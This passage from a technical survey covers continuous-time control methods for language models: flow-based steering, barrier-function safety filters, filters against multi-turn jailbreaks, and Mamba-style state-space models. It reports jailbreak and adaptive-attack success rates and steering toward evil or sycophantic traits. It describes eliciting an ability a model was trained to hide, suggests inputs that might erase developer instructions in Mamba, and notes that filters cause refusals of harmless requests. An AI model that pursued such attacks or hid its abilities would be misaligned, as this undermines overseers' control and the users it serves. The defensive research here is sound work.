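where c is the description, such as "phrases indicating time". The network resembles a single transformer layer. It reads the description and the activations of the current and earlier tokens, so different tokens can move in different directions.

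Training uses texts that already show the concept. The program moves the activations through three Euler steps at layer 20, runs the rest of the frozen language model to predict the text, and adjusts the velocity network to make the text more probable. It picks T at random between 0.5 and 2 during training so that users can later choose the strength. A second term in the training objective discourages the network from using the same direction for every concept.

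The main test was AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards thousands of concepts. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 1.5 for ratings of 2, 2 and 1 and zero if any rating is zero. On concepts absent from training, the averages were:

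| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt written by GPT-4o-mini for the concept | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, a network that produces one fixed vector per concept | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| Flow-based activation steering | 1.015 | 1.113 |

Simple prompts had outperformed earlier steering methods on this benchmark, so the result for the 2B model is a substantial advance. The lead on the 9B model is only 0.022, and the two methods may well be equal there, since sampling error for an average over 100 concepts was about 0.04 on the 2B model. Steering made generation about 50% slower on the 2B model and 40% slower on the 9B model.

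None of the three ratings measures whether the answer is true. In one published example, the concept was numerical references and the question was why stars are hard to see from a city. The steered model mentioned "181,000 artificial lights" and $1,200 in environmental damage, figures that look invented. Its answer scored 1.2, while a prompted answer without numbers scored zero.

Here the number of steps mattered more than it did for ODESteer. On the 2B model, the score was 0.837 with one step, 0.970 with two and 1.015 with three, and ten steps brought no significant further gain. Jin and colleagues also found that the paths bend. In a model with ten steps and T = 2, the late steps pointed in similar directions to one another (cosines above 0.7) but not to the early steps (cosines below 0.25).

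This shows that several steps help, but not that the network has learned a continuous flow, because each version used the same number of steps in training and in use. Applying a network three times also gives it more computation than applying it once, much as extra layers would. A better test of continuity would train the network with three steps and then run it with thirty, as in Jemley's solver invariance test.

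The number of solver steps can matter even when the result is a fixed vector. *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) solves a differential equation to construct a vector that makes a model reveal an ability it was trained to hide. In one case, accuracy rose from 1% with one step to 61% with forty.

### Towards noise and back

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, also use one network for many descriptions, but train it by *flow matching*, a technique from image generation. The program draws a vector of random noise a₀ and a real activation a₁, and joins them by a straight line:

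a(t) = (1 − t) a₀ + t a₁

The velocity along this line is a₁ − a₀. The network takes as input a point on the line, the time t and a description of the text that a₁ came from, and learns to predict the velocity. Many different lines pass near any given point, so it learns an average of their velocities. Following the learned velocity from t = 0 to t = 1 turns noise into an activation typical of text that fits the description.

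To edit an activation, the program first runs the equation backwards from steering time t = 1 to an earlier time τ, conditioned on a description of the current text. It then runs the equation forwards to t = 1, conditioned on a description of the desired text. The edit is stronger when τ is earlier.

Suppose activations are single numbers with a Gaussian distribution of variance 1, and their mean is 2 under the current description and 6 under the desired one. If the program takes an activation of 3 all the way back to noise and then forwards, it ends at 7, an increase of 4, which is the difference in means. If the program goes back only to τ = 0.5, the activation ends at about 4.17. So in the simplest case this method, like ODESteer, reduces to moving along the difference in means.

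Shi and colleagues compared UniSteer with other methods on three models. These are the results for the largest, Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Strength of a requested personality trait (0–100) | Truthful and informative | AxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.1 | 85.9% | 0.00 |
| Difference in means | 80.7 | 81.5% | 0.11 |
| LoReFT, a small learned edit for each task | 42.8 | 84.0% | 0.60 |
| ODESteer | 11.7 | 87.7% | 0.08 |
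| UniSteer | 81.8 | 90.8% | 0.68 |

On Llama-3.2-1B, UniSteer scored lower than ODESteer on truthfulness (68.0% against 72.5%) and lower than LoReFT on AxBench. ODESteer's low scores for traits and concepts suggest that its success with truthfulness and toxicity doesn't extend to every kind of steering. The AxBench figures are not comparable with those for flow-based activation steering, which come from different models and concepts. The traits in the first column were evil, sycophancy and hallucination, so a high score there means the method can make a model behave badly on request.

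In practice, the method also departs from the equation the network learned. A setting called the guidance scale amplifies the difference between the velocity with a description and the velocity without one. Shi and colleagues tuned it separately for each model and benchmark, with values up to 30 for personality traits and up to 70 for AxBench. At such values, the activation follows a much more extreme path than the one that turns noise into typical activations, and the Gaussian example no longer predicts the size of the edit.

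UniSteer can also classify text, for instance as toxic or harmless. The program takes an activation back to an earlier time and forwards again under the description "toxic", repeats this under "harmless", and chooses the description that returns the activation closer to its starting point. This was 80% to 85% accurate on a toxicity benchmark, which is surprising because solving the differential equation exactly, backwards and then forwards under the same velocity, would return the activation to its starting point for every description. Unless the program uses different guidance in the two directions, the classifier therefore relies on the errors of its Euler steps, and a more accurate solver should make it worse.

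## Barrier functions: keeping a model's state inside a safe set

Zhao and colleagues call the score in ODESteer a barrier function, but their method raises the score for a fixed steering time. Control engineers normally use barrier functions in a filter that overrides the ordinary controller only when the state approaches the edge of the safe set too fast. Researchers have designed such filters for language models in layer time, in token time and over the turns of a conversation.

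### Two conditions and a filter

Suppose the heated room must stay at 16 °C or above. Let h = x − 16, which is non-negative exactly when the room is warm enough. The aim is to make the safe temperatures a *forward invariant set*, one that the system never leaves once it is inside. For a continuous-time system, it is enough that

dh/dt ≥ −α h

at every moment, for some α > 0. (An increasing function α(h) that is zero at h = 0 can replace the product.) The score may fall, but it has to fall more slowly as it gets closer to zero. It then stays at or above h(0) · e^(−αt), which is never negative.

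With α = 0.5 per hour, an outdoor temperature of 5 °C and a timer that holds the heater at 2, the condition holds at 20 °C but fails at 16.5 °C. At 20 °C, h is 4, so the room may cool by up to 2 degrees per hour, and it cools by 1. At 16.5 °C, the limit is 0.25 degrees per hour, but the room cools by 0.3. If the timer kept the heater at 2, the room would go on cooling to 15 °C.

The discrete-time condition is

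h(x(k+1)) ≥ q h(x(k)), with 0 ≤ q < 1

With q = 0.6 and hourly steps, a room at 20 °C must be at least 18.4 °C after one hour and at least 17.44 °C after two. A larger q makes the condition stricter, while q = 0 requires only that the next state be safe. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) writes the fraction as 1 − γ and states that a system that starts in the safe set and satisfies the condition at every step never leaves the set.

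The two versions agree if the continuous condition holds throughout the step. With α = 0.5, h keeps at least e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, of its starting value over one hour. The continuous version needs a differentiable score and the state's velocity, because dh/dt is the gradient of h multiplied by that velocity. The discrete version needs no derivatives, but the controller must predict the state an input will lead to before applying it.

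Either condition can serve as a *safety filter*, which picks the input closest to the proposed one that satisfies the condition. In continuous time, the input u often enters linearly. The condition then has the form a·u ≥ b, and the filter changes a proposed input u₀ to

u = u₀ + max(0, b − a·u₀) a / |a|²

At 16.5 °C, this raises the heater from 2 to 2.05. At 16 °C, it raises the heater to 2.2, which exactly balances the heat losses. Cheng and Amo Alonso's controller uses the same projection, but it limits the score itself, whereas a barrier limits how fast the score falls. A filter could also wait until the state reaches the boundary and then switch to an emergency action. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that this interferes least in principle but can make the system switch back and forth erratically.

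A filter works only if some available input satisfies the condition. When the outdoor temperature is 5 °C, a room at 22 °C loses 3.4, so a heater that supplies at most 3 can't hold it at that temperature. The function h = x − 22 therefore separates warm rooms from cool ones correctly but isn't a *control barrier function*, which requires a suitable input at every safe state.

### Steering one token through the layers

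Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, use the continuous condition in layer time. They extend the particle model of Geshkovski and colleagues with the small per-token networks. They also change the architecture so that a controller can move the first token's activation throughout the depth of the network. In practice this would be an extra token in front of the prompt. For k tokens,

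dy₁/dt = P u

dyᵢ/dt = P [attention + per-token network], for i = 2, …, k

where P keeps each activation on a fixed ellipsoid. The first token goes wherever the controller sends it, and the later tokens feel its position through attention. The safety score is

h = c − s(yₖ)

where s is a toxicity classifier and c the highest permitted toxicity. It depends only on the last activation yₖ, which determines the next token's probabilities.

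This creates a difficulty. The rate of change of h depends on the velocity of the last token, which in turn depends on where the first token is. It doesn't depend on how fast the first token is moving, and that is all the input u determines. So u does not appear in dh/dt at all. It appears only after a second differentiation, which brings in the first token's velocity. A boiler that warms a room through a radiator behaves in the same way: lighting it changes nothing about the room's rate of warming at that instant, only how that rate will develop. The simplest equations with this property are

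dy₁/dt = u, dy₂/dt = y₁, h = y₂

for which dh/dt = y₁ and d²h/dt² = u.

Silvestre and colleagues therefore use a second-order barrier. They define

h₁ = dh/dt + α h

and require dh₁/dt ≥ −α₁ h₁, which u can influence. This keeps h₁ non-negative, and a non-negative h₁ is just the original condition on h. The starting state must satisfy both h ≥ 0 and h₁ ≥ 0. Take α = 1 and h = 0.3. If h is falling at a rate of 0.2, then h₁ = 0.1 and the guarantee applies. If it is falling at 0.5, then h₁ = −0.2, and the state is outside the guaranteed set even though its score is still positive.

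### "Almost every choice of weights"

The filter works only if the input affects h₁. That effect is −∇s · M P u, where M contains the derivatives of the last token's velocity with respect to the first token's position. If M is invertible and the classifier's gradient isn't zero, some input always satisfies the condition.

Silvestre and colleagues prove that M is invertible for almost every choice of attention weights, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of all weights. In the same sense, a number drawn at random from an interval is almost never exactly 0.5. The determinant of M is an analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume. A single example with a nonzero determinant therefore completes the proof. In their example, the last token attends equally to every token and all the value matrices are the identity,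 which makes M a multiple of the identity.

However, this argument treats one state at a time. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* that the exceptional weights can differ from state to state. Suppose the strength of the input's effect were w − y, where w is a weight and y the state. Only the weight w = y fails at a given state, but every weight fails at some state, because the input does nothing when y = w. A deployed model has one set of weights and passes through many states, so the result doesn't rule out that it will reach a state where control fails. The final corollary of Silvestre and colleagues requires M to be invertible throughout a region, which the proof doesn't establish.

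An invertible M can also have very small entries, because each attention head's contribution to M is proportional to the last token's attention weight on the first token. If that weight is 0.001 in every head, the filter may need a very large input to have any effect, and the theory sets no limit on the input's size.

Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe the assumptions as mild in their survey. This is true of the condition on the weights, but the condition on the classifier is harder to meet. The classifier's score must be a twice-differentiable function of the last activation, whereas the token the model picks changes abruptly when the two leading logits swap places. One can always smooth the score, but the smoothed version is least reliable near such a swap, where one candidate token may be harmless and the other harmful.

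Silvestre and colleagues leave controller design for later work and report no experiments. Their theorem holds only for the differential equation, not for a transformer's separate layers.

### Adding a margin

A state with h = 0.001 satisfies the barrier condition, but a small error in the model or the classifier would be enough to make it unsafe. Singh and colleagues keep the first-token controller and add a margin ε that the score must not enter, plus a higher target level h_c. They use a *barrier Lyapunov function*,

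V(h) = log( h / (h − ε) )

which becomes infinite as h falls to ε. With ε = 0.1, V is 0.41 at h = 0.3, 0.69 at h = 0.2 and 2.4 at h = 0.11. The filter requires

dV/dt ≤ −β [V(h) − V(h_c)]

With β = 2 and h_c = 0.3, a score of 0.2 must rise by at least 0.12 per unit of depth, while a score of 0.4 may fall by up to 0.28. Singh and colleagues prove that under this condition the score never drops below h_c, or below its starting value if that was lower. The proof assumes that the score isn't falling too fast at the start and that the state stays in a region where the input has an effect.

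Their simulation has two tokens on a circle and one attention head. The toxicity of the last token is 1 − cos θ, where θ is its angle from a fixed "safe" direction, and the highest permitted toxicity is 0.5. The safe set therefore consists of all angles up to 60°, and the margin begins at about 53°. Over 150 random starts, the results were:

| | Ordinary barrier | With margin |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to the boundary (h) | 0.080 | 0.340 |
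| The same as an angle | 55° | 33° |
| Trials that crossed h = 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Trials that entered the margin, h < 0.1 | – | 1.3% |
| Typical size of the input (root mean square) | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The new filter clearly keeps a greater distance, but the comparison is a little unfair because the ordinary barrier wasn't designed to keep any. An ordinary barrier built on h − 0.3 instead of h would also push the score back towards 0.3, but the simulation doesn't include one. The new filter also needed inputs 56 times as large to keep the extra distance.

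The theorem rules out the failures seen in two of the 150 trials (1.3%). Singh and colleagues plausibly suggest that they occurred because the theorem assumes the controller updates its input continuously, while the simulation recomputes it at intervals and holds it constant in between. The required correction changes very quickly near the margin, so a short delay matters most there. They haven't yet confirmed this explanation by repeating the trials with shorter intervals. If they are right, the continuous-time guarantee did not always hold, even for a two-token system, when the controller ran in discrete steps.

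Small disturbances caused more trials to cross h = 0. When an adversary could change the input by up to 0.1, 18% of trials crossed with the new filter and 55% with the ordinary one. At 0.2, 65% and 78% crossed, respectively. Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed language models, and they note that their model omits several features, including separate layers, causal attention and random sampling.

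### A barrier on the activations of real models

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) test a barrier function on actual language models. Their method, BarrierSteer, works in token time and acts on the newest token's activation at layer 20. To obtain h, they recorded activations while models answered harmful requests, then trained a five-layer network to give positive values to activations from safe answers and negative values to those from unsafe ones. Each label applies to a whole answer, so even the harmless opening words of an unsafe answer count as unsafe.

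Let a(t) be the new activation and a(t−1) the previous token's. BarrierSteer treats the difference between them as a velocity. It finds the vector u closest to that difference for which

∇h(a(t)) · u ≥ −α h(a(t))

and replaces a(t) with a(t−1) + u. This is the continuous condition, with each token counted as one unit of time.

Suppose activations are single numbers, h(a) = a, and α = 0.01, the strength used in the main experiments. If the previous activation was 0.5 and the model now computes −0.3, the condition requires u ≥ 0.003, and the filter changes the new activation to 0.503, effectively cancelling the fall in the score. But if the previous activation was also −0.3, the same correction only brings the new one to −0.297. At this strength, BarrierSteer is much better at keeping an activation in the safe set than at bringing one back.

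With steps this long, the condition can also hold when the new activation is unsafe. Let h(a) = a² − 1, so that activations below −1 or above 1 are safe, and suppose the model jumps from −1.1 to 0.9. The score drops from 0.21 to −0.19. But the slope of h at 0.9 is 1.8 and the step is +2, so the score seems to be rising at a rate of 3.6. The condition therefore holds, and the filter leaves the unsafe activation unchanged. The discrete condition would have rejected the step for any q, since it compares the two scores directly. Tran and colleagues prove their guarantee by assuming that a simple local equation describes each step well. This jump violates that assumption, and how often real activations do so is an empirical question.

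The main experiments used nine known methods of attack, with 320 harmful requests for training and 80 different ones for testing. A tenth attack, absent from the training data, adapts itself to the defended model. Each cell gives the rate without and with BarrierSteer:

| Model | Success of known attacks | Success of the adaptive attack | Harmless requests refused | School mathematics solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
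| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28% → 32% | 74% → 74% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20% → 21% | 64% → 63% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 42% → 43% | 21% → 21% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 28% → 29% | 25% → 13% |

These are strong results against known attacks. With SaP, the most similar earlier method, the attacks still succeeded 8% of the time on Gemma and 24% on Ministral. The adaptive attack is the better test of a defence, and its success rate depends heavily on the model. On Gemma, the rate also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Tran and colleagues' claim that the models kept their other abilities is true for three of the four, but Qwen lost half of its mathematics score, as it did with several competing methods.

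Increasing the strength α makes the adaptive attack succeed less often but makes the model refuse more harmless requests. On Qwen, raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the attack's success rate from 25% to 13% and raised refusals of harmless requests from 29% to 60%. At α = 1, the attack succeeded in 3% of cases, the model refused 77% of harmless requests, and its MMLU score fell from 56% to 38%.

The projection has a closed form, so correcting a token takes only 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 140 to 191 milliseconds for SaP, which searches for its correction by gradient descent.

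Designers can also combine several barriers. BarrierSteer merges them with a smooth version of the minimum,

B = −(1/κ) log Σ e^(−κ hᵢ)

With κ = 10 and two barriers at 0.2 and 0.5, B is 0.195, slightly below the lower one, so keeping B non-negative keeps both barriers non-negative. Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers on separate categories of harm. Without steering, Qwen gave harmful answers to 22.8% of the test prompts. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%. With linear probes instead of neural networks, the rate for all 14 together was 2.9%, so curved boundaries helped.

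### Filtering tokens

A filter that acts on the text itself can apply the discrete condition exactly, because the next state is the current text plus one token. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) develops such a filter, first presented in *CBF-LLM* (2024). The filter scores the text with each candidate token appended, and sets the token's probability to zero if the new score is below q times the current one. It then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that this is the smallest change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, that excludes the rejected tokens.

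Suppose the current score is 0.5, q = 0.6, and three tokens have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the tokens would lead to scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, the filter removes the first because its score is below the required 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The probabilities of the other two rise to about 73% and 27%. With q = 0, all three tokens would pass.

In the experiment, Llama 3 8B continued 50 openings from Reddit posts by 30 tokens. The score came from a RoBERTa model that classifies text as positive, neutral or negative, and h was the positive value minus the larger of the other two. Miyaoka and Inoue chose openings that had a positive score but led to a negative one without the filter. Another language model then rated the finished texts:

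| Filter | Positivity | Naturalness | Rejected tokens per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0 |
| q = 0 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 368 |
| q = 0.4 | 0.363 | 0.364 | 469 |
| q = 0.8 | 0.385 | 0.327 | 575 |
| q = 1 | 0.660 | 0.324 | 10,500 |

At q = 1, where the score may never fall, the sample text ended in a string of cheerful hashtags. Miyaoka and Inoue conclude that q should be less than 1, and equate q = 1 with a plain blocklist. But by their formula, the blocklist is q = 0, which rejects a token only if it makes the text unacceptable. The barrier then compares less well with the blocklist, because raising q from 0 to 0.6 does not consistently improve either positivity or naturalness. Most of the benefit therefore comes from rejecting unacceptable text, and little from limiting how fast the score falls.

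The classifier, trained on complete texts, is another weak point because the filter applies it to fragments. A sentence that begins "You are clumsy, but" may end as a compliment. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore also tested a version that evaluates three tokens at a time. With only two candidate sequences per step, none of its texts had a non-positive score, compared with 30% for a method that simply picks the better candidate. *RBCBF* also lets the program return to an earlier point in the text, on the view that a violation usually builds up over many tokens. *Topic Maintenance in Large Language Models Using Control Barrier Functions*, by Senoo, Inoue and Miyaoka, uses the token filter to keep a chatbot on a given subject.

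### Filtering messages in a conversation

Some attackers spread a harmful request over several messages that look harmless one by one. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, respond with a barrier in turn time. They convert messages and answers into vectors and train a network f to update a hidden state:

x(k) = f(x(k−1), u(k))

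where u(k) is the user's message at turn k. They call the message the control input, although it is really a disturbance, and the designer decides only whether to let it through.

A second network predicts how a judge would rate the model's answer. The filter's score is the predicted probability of an unsafe rating minus the probability of the most likely safe rating, so here negative values are safe. The filter blocks the message if the score is at least −η, where η is a small safety threshold.

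Hu and colleagues count a conversation as safe only if no plausible next message could lead to an unsafe answer, now or later. A conversation with only acceptable answers so far can still be unsafe, just as a car heading for a wall too fast to stop is unsafe before it hits anything. This is the right notion of safety for a barrier, but nobody can list all plausible messages. The training therefore assumes that the recorded attack message was the worst possible one at each turn, which is false if a more inventive attacker could find a worse one.

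The training conversations came from GPT-3.5-turbo, but the filter also worked on models outside the training data. On GPT-4o, the success rates of three multi-turn attacks fell from 57–73% to 4–33%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they fell from 10–22% to 4–12%.

The results were sensitive to the choice of η. For Llama-3-8B, raising it from 0 to 0.001 reduced the success rates from between 12% and 36% to between 4% and 18%, but the MMLU score dropped from 65% to 47% because the filter blocked ordinary exam questions. Such a small change can only matter if many scores lie very close to zero. In one published conversation, the score was −0.56 at the first turn, −0.0010 at the third, −0.22 at the fifth and +0.0002 at the sixth, where the unfiltered model gave an unsafe answer. A barrier's value should indicate how close the state is to leaving the safe set, and this one hardly does. *Control Barrier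 Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026), a paper on robot planning, avoids a similar problem by training an unbounded signed score instead of a classifier, so that its gradient doesn't vanish.

### When the score is wrong

Each of these methods has a theorem guaranteeing that a score will stay on the safe side of a threshold. The theorem applies to a differential equation for the first-token controllers, a local approximation for BarrierSteer, and a learned model of the dialogue for the conversation filter. Only the token filter's guarantee applies to the system that actually runs, because the program checks the real text after each candidate token.

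Errors in the model of the system are the more manageable problem. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves a discrete-time result for learned models in general. If the model's prediction is off by at most e at each step, and h changes by at most L times any change in the state, the guarantee weakens from h ≥ 0 to

h ≥ −L e / (1 − q)

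With L = 2, e = 0.05 and q = 0.5, the score may fall to −0.2. With q = 0.9, it may fall to −1, because a score below zero then recovers more slowly and errors accumulate. A higher, more cautious q is therefore less robust to this kind of error. In either case, the designer can compensate by requiring a margin of the same size.

A margin can also compensate for error in the score, provided the error can be bounded. Singh and colleagues show that if a smooth score differs from the intended classifier by at most 0.04, a margin of 0.1 on the score leaves a margin of at least 0.06 on the classifier. But this bound only relates one classifier to another. No such bound exists for the difference between a toxicity classifier and what people would consider toxic, and an attacker will search for texts where that difference is large.

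*Latent Safety Filters* (2026) studies a cart on a track whose safety filter receives only a compressed, learned description of the state. In one run, the cart reached the true limit, h = 0, while the learned barrier's value was still 0.26. That value would not have triggered a filter that relied on it, under either the continuous or the discrete condition.

For language models, the token filter shows this gap most clearly, because its guarantee holds exactly. With q = 0, the classifier's score stayed non-negative, but the positivity rating from the second model rose only from 0.24 to 0.37. BarrierSteer's result on Gemma is harder to interpret. The adaptive attack succeeded in 53% of cases, perhaps because the barrier gave harmful activations a positive score, or perhaps because the correction at layer 20 failed to keep the score positive. Recording the barrier's score during successful attacks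 would show which explanation is right, and so whether the designer needs better training data or a better controller.

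## Continuous time along the text: controlled differential equations, state-space models and diffusion

An ordinary language model writes text in discrete steps, and nothing between two steps affects what it writes. A filter on tokens can therefore check the next state exactly, but a continuous description has to add something between the tokens. Researchers have joined tokens into continuous paths, assigned them durations, and built models that gradually turn noise into a whole text.

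### Two meanings of "controlled"

In the equation dx/dt = f(x, u), the input u sets a rate of change, so its effect depends on how long it lasts. A *controlled differential equation* has a different form:

dZ = f(Z) dX

Here a path X drives the state Z, and Z changes only when X changes. Suppose the heated room is perfectly insulated, and let Q be the total heat supplied so far, measured in degrees. Then dx = dQ. When Q rises by 5, the room warms by 5 degrees, whether that takes a minute or a day.

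The two forms overlap when X changes smoothly, because dividing by dt then gives dZ/dt = f(Z) dX/dt, an ordinary control system whose input is the rate of change of X. "Controlled" means only that X drives Z. No designer has to choose X, which could be a recording of a patient's heartbeat. If the passing of time also matters, one adds time as another component of the path. For example, the temperature x of a room that loses heat then follows dx = −0.2 (x − 10) dt + dQ.

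Without that extra component, the speed at which X moves along its path does not affect Z's final value. This suits text, where only the tokens and their order matter.

### Three words as a path

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, "dog", "bites" and "man", and let X have one component for each. Reading a token raises its component steadily by 1. Let the state consist of two numbers, p and q, with

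dp = q dX(dog) + 0.69 p dX(bites)

dq = p dX(man)

While X(dog) rises from 0 to 1, p grows by q. "Bites" doubles p, because 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, and "man" adds p to q. Starting from p = q = 1, the two word orders give:

| Text | After one word | After two words | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog bites man | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | (4, 5) |
| man bites dog | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | (4, 2) |

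Both paths run from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), but along different edges of a cube. Their end states differ because the three operations don't commute. If each word only multiplied p and q by fixed factors, any order would give the same result.

Every prompt can serve as such a path, but most paths don't correspond to any text. One example is the path straight across the cube, where all three words rise together, which ends at about (4.6, 3.4). A designer who used calculus to search for the best path would have to round it to tokens afterwards, much as with soft prompts. The equation also assigns a state to a half-read word, which an ordinary language model never computes. Halfway through "bites", for example, p has grown by a factor of 1.41.

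An existing model may not follow an equation of this kind. The theory fits state-space models such as Mamba better than transformers, because a transformer's key-value cache grows with the text, while Z has a fixed size.

### From a linear equation to a recurrence

A state-space model starts from a linear differential equation. For a single number h in the state,

dh/dt = a h + b x

where x is the input and a is negative, so that old information fades. Text supplies one input per token, so the designer has to decide what x does in between. The usual answer, the *zero-order hold*, keeps x constant for a step of length Δ. With a constant input, h approaches the equilibrium −bx/a, and its distance from that equilibrium shrinks by the factor e^(aΔ). Rearranging gives

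h(k+1) = e^(aΔ) h(k) + [(e^(aΔ) − 1)/a] b x(k)

In the heated room, a is −0.2 and the input term bx is 2 + u. With hourly steps, the rule becomes

h(k+1) = 0.819 h(k) + 0.906 (2 + u)

From 20 °C with the heater off, this gives 18.19 °C, the true value, which the Euler step did not give. The recurrence is exact at the end of each hour if the input is constant during that hour.

S4, an early model of this type, uses the same Δ for every token, while Mamba computes Δ from the token. With a = −1, a token with Δ = 0.1 leaves 90% of the old state in place, and one with Δ = 3 leaves 5%. Δ is formally a length of time, but it works as a gate that determines how much the model forgets, and it doesn't correspond to any duration in the text.

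### How closely the code follows the equation

The paper that introduced Mamba describes the zero-order hold, but Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mamba-3* that its published code keeps the factor e^(aΔ) and replaces the coefficient of the input with Δ. For a = −1 and Δ = 0.1, this hardly matters, since the coefficient is 0.1 instead of 0.095, but for Δ = 3 it is 3 instead of 0.95. Training can compensate by learning a different b, so the model may lose nothing, but at long steps it no longer approximates the equation it is meant to discretize.

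Lahoti and colleagues show that one can derive the coded rule as a cruder approximation, and then propose a better one, which also uses the previous token's input:

h(k) = e^(aΔ) h(k−1) + (1 − λ) Δ e^(aΔ) b(k−1) x(k−1) + λ Δ b(k) x(k)

With λ = 1, this is the old rule. With λ close to ½, it is a version of the trapezoidal rule from numerical analysis, and its error per step scales with Δ³ instead of Δ². However, the model performed better when λ was learned without constraints, which gave up the guarantee of accuracy. The differential equation was therefore useful as a source of new recurrences, even though staying close to it did not help.

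The exponential also restricts what the recurrence can do. A model could work out whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s by flipping the sign of h at every 1. Mamba-2 can't solve this task because e^(aΔ) is positive for any real a, so h can shrink but never changes sign. Mamba-3 uses complex numbers, which let each 1 rotate the state by half a turn. An Euler step could flip the sign without complex numbers, since 1 + aΔ is −1 when aΔ = −2. This is the same overshoot that made a residual layer a poor approximation of its differential equation, but it would be useful here.

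With 1.5 billion weights, the best version of Mamba-3 was on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate than a transformer on a set of language tasks, and 1.9 points more accurate than Mamba-2. The new rule is only one of several changes behind that gain. Developers already combine layers like Mamba-2 with attention in large models, so the theory of these recurrences concerns systems in use.

### State-space models as controlled equations

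Muca Cirone, Orvieto and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Selective State-Space Models*, write both S4 and Mamba as linear controlled differential equations,

dZ = Σ Aᵢ Z dωᵢ + B dξ

where the paths ω and ξ are computed from the input. In S4, ω is just time. In Mamba, ω is the sum of all the step lengths Δ so far, so the text determines how fast the clock runs.

For Mamba, the derivation lets the steps shrink towards zero and replaces the smooth function that computes Δ with a simpler one. A trained Mamba has steps of ordinary size, so Mamba is a linear controlled differential equation only in the limit of small steps. Away from that limit, the two differ only in how new input enters the state. They carry the old state forward in the same way, because if ω rises steadily by Δ, the exact solution multiplies the state by e^(ΔA), as Mamba does.

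The main theorems describe which functions of the whole input path such an equation can approximate. If the matrices Aᵢ are dense, meaning that every number in the state can affect every other, an equation with a large enough state can approximate any continuous function on a suitable set of paths. This holds even if the matrices are random and only the final readout is trained. Mamba's matrices are diagonal, so each number in the state evolves separately, and a single layer can approximate far fewer functions. The weight it gives an earlier token can depend on the total of what came afterwards, but not on its order. With enough layers stacked, a diagonal model can approximate the same functions as a dense one.

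Muca Cirone and colleagues tested this on a task like following five cups through a series of shuffles. The model reads the shuffles one by one and must track the overall rearrangement. A dense linear equation with one block reached 90% accuracy at every length tested, up to 20 shuffles, and so did a classical recurrent network. S4, Mamba and a transformer needed more blocks as the sequences got longer, and none of them reached 90% at length 20 with four blocks. Their failure depended partly on the rest of the architecture, since earlier work had reached 90% at this length with four specially designed blocks.

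Dense matrices need too many weights to be practical in large models. With 1,000 numbers in the state and 1,000 input components, they need about a billion weights, while diagonal matrices need a million. *Structured Linear CDEs* (Walker, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that several structures with fewer weights keep the full range of dense matrices. One divides the state into blocks and mixes numbers only within each block. With blocks of ten, it needs about ten million weights. The theorem doesn't cover blocks of a fixed size, because it requires the blocks to grow without limit as the state grows. However, a block-diagonal model did well on the shuffling task with a single layer. *ParallelFlow* (2025) applies the same differential-equation view to DeltaNet, a relative of the transformer with a fixed-size memory, and derives a more general version of it.

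None of this requires text to be continuous. Diagonal matrices also commute in discrete time, and the shuffles come one at a time. Continuous time mainly contributes a well-developed theory of paths. It is more directly useful for measurements such as heart rates, which may arrive at irregular intervals. *LogSig-SSM* (2026) summarises stretches of such data by quantities that depend on the shape of the path and not on how densely it was sampled. A text cannot be sampled more densely, since there is nothing to sample between two tokens.

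### What stability means in Mamba

Mamba's values of a are negative and its steps Δ are positive, so each step shrinks what the state already contains. Muca Cirone and colleagues note that this keeps the recurrence stable, which makes training easier. The state also stays bounded if the inputs and step sizes are bounded.

According to Nosrati and colleagues, state-space models are where control theory can analyse a language model's internal workings, "ensuring bounded, reliable outputs". Such analysis does establish that a layer's state stays bounded, but not that the outputs are reliable, since a stable state can still be a bad one.

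The equation does make forgetting easy to calculate, which may be more useful for alignment. If a = −1 and each token has Δ = 0.01, then after 500 tokens that part of the state retains e^(−5), or 0.7%, of the trace left by an opening instruction. If Δ is 0.001, 61% remains. An attacker might therefore look for text that produces large steps and wipes out the developer's instructions. This would need to be tested on a trained model, since the model has many layers and may store an instruction in parts of the state that fade slowly. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* examines related properties in three Mamba models, including robustness to perturbations and sensitivity to a token's position, and could be a starting point for such tests.

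### Giving tokens a duration

For ordinary transformers, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, treat each token as lasting for some length of time. They replace the sum in attention with an integral over time, and let each token's vector stay constant for its duration d. The integral then turns back into a sum, in which token k receives the attention weight

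d(k) e^(s(k)) / Σ d(j) e^(s(j))

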